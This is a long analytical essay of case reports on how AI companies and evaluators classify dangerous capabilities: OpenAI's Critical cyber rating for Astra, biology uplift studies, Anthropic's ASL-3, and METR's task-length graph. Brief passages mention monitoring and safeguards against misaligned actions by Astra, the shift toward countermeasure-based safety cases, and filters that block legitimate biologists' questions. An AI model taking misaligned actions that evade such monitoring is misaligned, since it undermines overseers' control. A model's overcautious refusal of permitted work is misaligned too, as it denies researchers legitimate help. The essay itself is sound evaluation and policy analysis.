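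OpenAI's handling of Astra is the hardest test so far of how closely a company follows the wording of its own policy. The Preparedness Framework has a level above High, called Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI wrote this in 2025, it had no such standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

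On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and allowed the rest to continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. The pause followed the new test results and an earlier incident at the company Hugging Face that had not involved Astra. The largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework but had not yet updated it. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards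 sufficient. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of the model's development and add monitoring that, by its estimate, used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI also applied safeguards against misaligned actions by Astra in both internal and external use. This approach was broader than the one it had defended in February, though Astra was a more dangerous model. Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt depends on what "halt" means. On a strict reading, all development should have stopped until a Critical standard existed. OpenAI stopped the work that failed its new requirements and let the rest continue while it was still putting those requirements in place. The instruction doesn't define a Critical standard, specify who must approve it or require OpenAI to publish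 it, so outsiders can't tell from these documents when the halt should have ended.

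## Case report: tests of help with biological weapons

Two studies in early 2024 tested whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. RAND, an American research organisation, had small teams write plans with or without a language model. Experts graded the plans and found no statistically significant difference in workability between the two groups. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI described this as at most a mild uplift, and the increases were not statistically significant.

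Both results were easy to quote selectively. Opponents of regulation could present "no significant difference" as proof that chatbots were harmless, although a small study can easily miss a real effect, and supporters could repeat "uplift" and leave out "mild". Righetti (2024) pointed out in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that OpenAI had been fairly arbitrary in choosing a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern. Neither study involved laboratory work.

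### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped to develop it and left out explicitly hazardous material. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models for science, gives the results from 2025. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts.

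SecureBio uses the test to compare each new model with human experts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used it to help choose which models to give to beginners in the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, places Beam "among the highest-performing models" on "risk-relevant virology knowledge", which a customer could read as a boast and a security official could read as a warning.

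The test's contents have changed under the same name. The 2025 version had 322 questions. The Beam report describes a full set of 279, of which it used only the 107 that need no images, and it warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the whole test. The human baseline also depends on the question set. OpenAI has used another set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, on which the average human score was 40 percent, nearly twice the experts' score on the VCT. A difference in format probably explains much of this gap, so "better than the experts" tells readers little unless they know which questions the experts answered and how the testers marked the answers.

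Hong and colleagues object that people treat such tests as predictions of how much a model would help a novice, although experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. The objection is serious because the companies' biological thresholds are mostly about people with limited skills, while a correct answer to a virologist's question shows only that the model could help someone able to ask it.

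The tests are also becoming less useful for telling models apart. The Beam report compared 13 models on a related SecureBio test about human pathogens. All of them scored between 48.3 and 61 percent, above the experts' 31 percent. If a company set its threshold at the experts' level, all 13 models would exceed it.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had not used before. Filters check what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls make the model harder to steal. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed these safeguards. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them,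 and had ruled out a need for stronger ones on Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic gave two explanations for the decision that are not fully consistent. Its policy required the higher standard unless Anthropic had determined that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, which makes the safeguards sound compulsory. But Anthropic also called the launch a proactive decision, and wrote that the policy "allows" it to use a higher standard even when it is not sure that standard is needed. A regulator would care about the difference, since a company can drop a voluntary precaution more easily than a required one. Anthropic said it would keep testing and might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

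Anthropic began preparing the safeguards early because it expected a model to need them soon, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Filters and security controls take time to build and correct, so a company that waits for proof of danger may have both the proof and a finished model before its safeguards are ready.

Journalists and critics described the same decision differently. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries—And Triggers a New AI Safety Level* (2025) quoted Anthropic's concern that it could not "clearly rule out" the danger, but also wrote that the move showed "just how powerful and potentially dangerous" AI had become. Crouse (2025) described the new security measures for TechRepublic under a promotional headline, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly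 backpedalling on its safety commitments*, reported that TIME had published a story about the safeguards before the launch and then temporarily removed it. According to the post, the story said evaluators had found that the model might be able to help novices build bioweapons. This wording makes it sound as if evaluators had discovered a danger, rather than lacked the evidence to rule one out.

### ChatGPT Agent and the High classification

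On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) defines High as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but it applied the safeguards for High. The table compares the model's results on three of OpenAI's tests with those of earlier models and of people.

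| Test | Compared with other models | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | No higher than earlier models | Above the human average of 40 percent |
| 108 questions about faulty laboratory instructions | The highest score | Below the median expert, who scored 42 percent |
| Questions about practical know-how | Web access helped somewhat | Above 63 percent, the 80th percentile of experts, but below the 80 percent that experts reached by consensus |

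One of these comparisons had changed even though the model had not. OpenAI had earlier reported that o3 scored 43 percent on the questions about faulty instructions, one point above the median expert. After OpenAI did more to stop models from finding the answers online, o3's score fell below the median expert's. Anyone who had cited the first score as proof of expert ability would have had to withdraw that claim.

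Outside testers had mixed results too. SecureBio picked ten questions that o3 usually got wrong and that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But on the hardest VCT questions, ChatGPT Agent failed just as o3 had. During some of SecureBio's tests the product seemed to change, and it began to answer after one short step of reasoning instead of a long search. Its scores on those tests fell below o3's, so they are poor evidence of what the model could do at its best.

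OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse requests. They rated its success at their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, and that a beginner would still need practical skill and judgement. They also found wrong details that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work. Someone could quote these specialists to argue either that the model was dangerous or that it was unreliable.

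OpenAI based its decision more on the trend than on any single score. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and it reasoned that several small improvements could carry a model over the threshold even if none looked important. This is sensible, but outsiders can't tell from this argument which step crossed the threshold, so they have nothing definite to check.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High "even without definitive evidence of risk", and its *Risky Business* recommends the approach to other developers. Some of the press reported the danger as a fact. The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) ended with the words "dangerous bioweapon development", although the article's summary said that the model "could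 also potentially" help novices. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) began by saying that the model "might" raise the risk. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* presented a classification of capability as one of risk, which also depends on the safeguards. *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, from the specialist AI publication Transformer, had an equally alarming headline but quoted in full OpenAI's sentence about the missing evidence.

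A researcher who follows companies' safety claims raised a different objection in *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The researcher argued that OpenAI's standard for protecting a High model from theft is so vague that outsiders could not disprove a claim to have met it. This objection matters more for safety than how dangerous the model was, which was the subject of most of the headlines. Once a company treats a model as dangerous, the quality of the safeguards matters more than the exact score.

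### Why passing and failing tell us different amounts

Righetti observed that a model that fails a dangerous capability test is probably safe, but nobody can be sure that a model that passes is dangerous, because answering virology questions is much easier than guiding a beginner through months of practical work.

Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models could really help a novice. A question test passes 95 percent of those, but also passes half of the 800 harmless ones:

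- Of the 590 models that pass, 190 are dangerous, or 32 percent.
- Of the 410 that fail, 10 are dangerous, or 2.4 percent.

Failing the test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to about 2.5 percent, while passing raises it only to about 30 percent. If harmless models pass 95 percent of the time, as dangerous ones do, a pass gives no information and the chance of danger stays at 20 percent. This is roughly the case for a test on which all 13 models beat the experts.

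How reassuring a failure is depends on how well testers elicit the model's capabilities. If they do this badly and only 60 percent of the dangerous models pass, then 80 of the 480 models that fail (17 percent) are dangerous, and the company learns very little from a failure. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies the step from "did not show the capability" to "cannot use it to cause harm" as a key premise of many safety cases.

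Precautionary classification follows from this when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 20 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. A company should then add safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. In the example, it could leave them off a model that failed a well-run test. It should add them to a model that passed, or to one that failed a badly run test, even if it doesn't believe that either model is probably dangerous.

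The phrase "could not rule out" can sound like caution, alarm or marketing because it doesn't give a probability, so readers supply their own. Someone who assumes 5 percent sees a careful company, while someone who assumes 60 percent sees a company releasing a dangerous model and relying on a filter to make it safe. A reader who thinks the danger is close to zero may notice that the company is also telling its customers how capable the model is. These motives can coexist, and readers can't tell from the phrase alone which was strongest. A company that spends money on safeguards and lets outsiders test them has given better evidence of caution than one that only announces a classification.

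People also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) contrast Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". An inconclusive test would allow release under the first rule but not the second. Precautionary classification is a compromise in which the company releases the model with the protections it would use if the model were known to be dangerous.

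Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted the argument that a model is safe because it cannot do harm would fail within a year. Companies would then have to argue that their countermeasures worked. For biology, ASL-3 and the High classification were early steps in that direction.

### Novices in the laboratory

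In 2024 Righetti proposed a much harder test. A large group of non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Righetti thought that experts and decision-makers might agree on what to do about an AI that passed. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a similar trial. Hong and colleagues described it in a paper, with Righetti as one of the senior authors.

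The trial had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work, without human guidance, on five tasks that served as a safe stand-in for part of the work of producing a virus. The models had their safety filters switched off and included Claude Opus 4 and later GPT-5, so the trial came close to directly testing what the companies had been unable to rule out.

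Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI reducing a novice's chance of success by about three quarters, or multiplying it by 2.6.

The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, expected 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The finding of "no significant difference" was again accurate but easy to misread.

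Other measures slightly favoured AI. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. Its biggest lead was on a task that 68.8 percent of its members completed, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. It was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it makes very large effects from the AI models tested unlikely.

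Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This resembles MacKenzie's observation about missile accuracy, in that the people using the tool were less impressed by it than those without it.

The trial does not directly measure what an attacker could do. The organisers made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, and they split it into separate tasks. But participants could work only during the sessions, and many used the AI in a limited way. Two in five of those who had it never gave it an image. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, helped fund the trial. It was consulted on parts of the design and had a seat on the board that approved publication, but Hong and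 colleagues say the funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run.

Righetti's asymmetry is reversed in a test as hard as this. For the same 1,000 models, "dangerous" now means that a model doubles a novice's odds of success. If the test has a 36 percent chance of detecting this and the usual 5 percent rate of false alarms, a positive result would raise the chance of danger from 20 to 64 percent, while a negative result would lower it only to 14 percent. The trial was a good reason to doubt the most alarming headlines, but a company that adds safeguards such as filters when the chance of danger reaches 5 percent should keep them after a negative result.

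Another study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), had a much more striking result. Novices solved biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets of problems for which there was an expert score. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. The two studies are compatible, because this one measured answers and the other measured work at a laboratory bench. But a campaigner could cite this study and a sceptic the other, each as the latest evidence on "novice uplift".

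People who thought that practical skill was the main obstacle took the result of Active Site's trial as confirmation, while others replied that the models of 2025 were not good enough. In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. For one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people with AI had planned the work correctly, and only 12 of them succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that many had used the wrong materials or method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate at the bench from 21 to 41 percent.

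Wrong advice from the models was one cause of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. They expect that new trials could show more uplift. That seems likely, but they can't know how many of the people with bad plans would have failed anyway. SecureBio had also taken a position in this dispute a week earlier, when its scientists argued in Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence. The counts from the notebooks are useful whether or not that argument is right.

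### The classifications in late 2026

Treating models as High in biology began as an exception and became routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeated the sentence about definitive evidence almost word for word. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, treats all three models in that family as High in biology, including the smallest and cheapest. At the US government's request, OpenAI had first offered those models to a small group of trusted partners. They were also High in cybersecurity, so the request can't be attributed to biology alone. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) focused on the self-improvement rating and mentioned only briefly that both GPT-6.2 models were rated High in biology.

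SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, the model scored about 61 percent on the VCT, compared with 21.6 percent for experts, and about the same on a new version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts. This was roughly three points better than GPT-6 Astra, but the model did worse than earlier ones on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct step change. The scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they measure what it knows, not what an ordinary user could get from it.

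OpenAI now has to look for evidence of a higher level of biological capability, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical. Some of the newer tests have little to do with novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself. OpenAI calls these tests exploratory. They add little to what the 2025 trial found about how much novices gain, although the models have improved a great deal since then.

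Press coverage continued to treat the danger as established. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), published by Axios in September, reported on how difficult it is to build safeguards when nobody knows how some AI systems will act. Active Site's results are consistent with a small effect, but the headline doesn't allow for that possibility.

### What people did with the label

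The label "High" did lead to joint action, most clearly in the testing of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio found that an early version, with its outer filters switched off, refused only about 2 percent of requests in one test of dangerous help, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version, and SecureBio confirmed before the release that it refused every request. This is a good case of cooperation without consensus, because the two organisations had to agree only that the model should refuse, not on how likely a novice was to succeed with its help.

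Newspaper readers had no part in that work and mostly saw the short version of the label, without the sentence about missing evidence. The uncertainty was lost mainly in the headlines, since OpenAI had put that sentence in the introduction to its system card and Anthropic had been just as open.

The label doesn't show that people disagree about what it would take to remove it. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful. In 2024, Righetti asked whether a 5 percent success rate would be frightening enough to justify drastic action. About 5 percent of the trial's participants with AI succeeded, as did a slightly higher share of those without it, but nobody had agreed beforehand what such a result should change. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might later remove the ASL-3 safeguards. By July 2026, its policy was to keep or improve the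 protections it had. That may well be the right decision for stronger models, but if no result can reverse a precaution, companies should defend it as a permanent rule.

If the models are less dangerous than the label suggests, the harm falls mainly on biologists and students whose legitimate questions the filters block, which Anthropic admits may occasionally happen. If the models are as dangerous as the label allows for, everyone depends on the filters, and outsiders know much less about how well those work than about how the models score on virology questions.

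## Case report: METR's graph of how long a task AI can complete

METR, the third-party evaluator that grew out of ARC's evaluations team, measures AI capability in units of time, which everyone understands, whereas a score on a virology test means little to anyone who isn't a virologist. METR's best-known graph plots AI models by release date against the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) began by saying that on some days the whole tech world seemed to be "hanging on the latest update to one graph".

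### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for the first version of the graph, published in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names, one of the shortest tasks, takes a person a few seconds. Converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. A computer marks every attempt, so each task needs a result it can check.

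METR timed skilled people on the same tasks, using more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours altogether. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if two people took one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks METR had no such timings, and its researchers estimated the length. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures. With logarithms to base 2, the curve is:

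p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β is how steeply p falls each time t doubles. The 50 percent time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h.

Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.6, an illustrative value. An 80 percent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31. The model would therefore have an 80 percent chance of success on tasks 2.31 doublings shorter than 4 hours, or about 48 minutes long. It would succeed on about 35 percent of 8-hour tasks, and would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person just over a minute.

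In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) lists as a misinterpretation the idea that a model with a 4-hour horizon can work alone for 4 hours, and adds that models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. The 50 percent success rate is also an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who delegates a particular two-hour task to the model needs to know which group it belongs to, and can't learn that from the horizon.

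### The results up to late 2026

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 percent success and about 15 minutes at 80 percent. Across 13 models released since 2019, the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 212 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if this trend continued, the 50 percent horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

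METR later enlarged the suite to about 230 tasks and called the result Time Horizon 1.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses the new figures, gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023. By February 2026, the suite had few tasks left that were hard enough to test the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the estimate depended largely on a handful of long tasks and the assumed shape of the curve.

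METR (2026) changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, and the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. A few careless failures on easy tasks had made the fitted success rate decline more slowly with task length, so it reached 50 percent at a longer length. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the graph, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

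METR published a new version on 20 November 2026 with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

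METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that a computer can't easily mark. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

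Adding longer tasks would not make every horizon measurable. METR says that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99 percent, and every model's measured horizon would be zero. METR also warned in January that horizons of months or years have no clear meaning yet. People usually do projects of that length with others, while METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no conversation with a manager or colleague.

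### The critics and METR's replies

During 2025 the leading models' horizon rose from about one hour to about four, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in that range. It argues that these are too few to support conclusions about when human-level AI will arrive or about American and Chinese progress. METR replies that the growth rate is better established than any single model's horizon. A batch of unusually easy tasks raises every model's result, so the slope of the graph changes little.

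METR also concedes that the shortage has become a problem. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR thinks the drop illustrates how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

#### Human timings

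The people METR timed were skilled but new to each project. On a small set of software problems from METR's own work, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. METR recommends thinking of a 2-hour task as 2 hours' work for a freelancer or a new employee. A manager who takes a 2-hour horizon to mean what an experienced team member does in 2 hours will expect far too much of the AI.

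The timings are also noisy. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and that correcting for noise might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, with a range of 0 to 60 percent. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent.

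The doubling time is steadier than the horizons themselves because an error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change it. If every task took half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve, but the slope of the graph would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would change the slope. METR reports a warning from one of its staff, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. This objection is stronger than the general complaint about noise because it concerns the recent acceleration, which is what makes the graph alarming.

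#### Messy work

Real work often involves unclear goals, missing information and other people. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 such features, and the average task had 3.2 of them. They thought that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each extra feature lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points. If that trend stayed linear, going from 3.2 features to 9 would lower the success rate by 47 points, but no task in the suite had more than 8 features, so the trend is untested beyond that point.

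Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. But the 2025 paper reports that models improved just as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves. Both claims are true, but an employer deciding what to automate this year needs to know the current success rate, while a forecaster needs to know how fast it is rising.

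METR has since found larger gaps, with horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, which would take nearly four years to close at the original rate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. It is therefore unsafe to project from METR's suite to ordinary office work, even for the newest models.

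#### The shape of the curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. METR replies that it has seen no slowdown, and that when the data may cover only the first half of an S-curve, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. Later measurements support METR. An S-curve can at most double after its midpoint, and the longest horizon METR had measured by July 2025 was under two hours, so a midpoint in June 2025 would imply a ceiling of about four hours at most. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

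Faster-than-exponential growth is harder to rule out. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves that matched the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. It also argues that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long, because METR ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In METR's own tests in March, by contrast, most of the alternative curves it tried made the 80 percent horizons longer. The 80 percent figures are therefore less reliable than the 50 percent ones, although 80 percent is closer to what most people mean by "can do".

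### What each group kept

Forecasters have used the graph most carefully, making predictions specific enough for METR's measurements to prove them wrong. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would reach a horizon of 24 hours on software tasks, at 50 percent success, by the end of the year, with the middle 60 percent of possibilities ranging from 15 to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments for expecting an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. The actual figure was much lower, and Greenblatt concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps.

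*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress from the AI Futures Project, also uses task length and assumes that each doubling comes sooner than the last. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion thread on LessWrong, a reader noticed that the scenario's line reached 4 hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's 80 percent horizon in August was 25 minutes. The reader took this as strong evidence against the assumption. METR says that a later model from the same forecasters is highly sensitive to how much growth speeds up. Changing that number alone moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing it. A reader who sees only the date could easily think that METR had measured something close to it.

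Other forecasts change the assumption about what drives the growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the horizon grows in proportion to computing power. Using OpenAI's own projection of its computing power, they find that models would complete one-month tasks with 80 percent success seven years later than the simple trend suggests. They leave the success rate and task type unchanged, but their model rules out AI speeding up its own development without more computing power, the possibility that worries many people who cite the graph.

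#### Companies

Kwa and colleagues hoped that measures like theirs would help companies decide on safeguards, but Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns the pace of progress, not the length of tasks. METR says that to estimate the pace of progress from task length, researchers would need to know how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic in November 2026, it used the company's internal data. Newsroom America reports that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, and that METR's published study was heavily redacted. Naam (2026) writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic required METR to remove the most compelling evidence.

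OpenAI and Google have adopted METR's unit and published time horizons for work inside their own companies. Naam compared these with METR-style horizons that others had extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it will improve.

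Known differences between the measures could explain much of this gap. Suppose that 15 percent of the tasks inside a company are impossible for anyone. To succeed on 80 percent of all tasks, a model then has to succeed on 94 percent of the rest. For the model in the worked example, this cuts the 80 percent horizon from 48 minutes to about 10, a factor of five. If the companies also measure length by the time their own staff would need, the contractors' slower pace adds another factor of 5 to 18. Together, these differences would produce a gap of 25 to 90 times even if METR made no errors. But Naam is right that the internal figure is the one to use for judging how much AI helps OpenAI's researchers.

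#### The press and social media

Coast FM told its readers that, according to METR, "AI is getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. It kept the limit to software but presented a doubling in task length as a doubling in quality. Fithian (2026) shows in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the two are not the same. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the horizon grows tenfold both times.

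Faisal's headline about "a week's worth of human work" leaves out the success rate and the type of task, though its second half adds that AI "still fails the judgment test". Faisal and Newsroom America both write that the original graph showed task length doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months, and four is close to what METR later found for recent models. Readers who rely on these articles will miss the acceleration, which was the main news.

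Social media posts left out more. Marcus complains in *The latest AI scaling graph* that none of the posts he saw considered whether a result about software might fail to apply to other kinds of thinking, even though the paper did not claim that it would apply. METR's employees have objected too. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, told MIT Technology Review that people are "reading too much into the graph" in a number of ways, according to the journalist Derek Thompson. Newsroom America's summary says MIT Technology Review blames the misreadings on the complexity of the measures.

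### Who works with the graph

Evaluators and forecasters do use the graph to coordinate their work. METR publishes its code and data, so ErnestScribbler could rerun the analysis and then ask METR for the records needed to test one remaining source of bias. The critic of the 80 percent horizons added an appendix in response to an issue that METR's Thomas Kwa pointed out. These people disagree about whether AI will soon automate research, but they can agree on what GPT-5 scored and what would count against a forecast. They also move between a loose common statement ("the horizon keeps doubling") and precise versions that suit their own models, as Star's concept requires.

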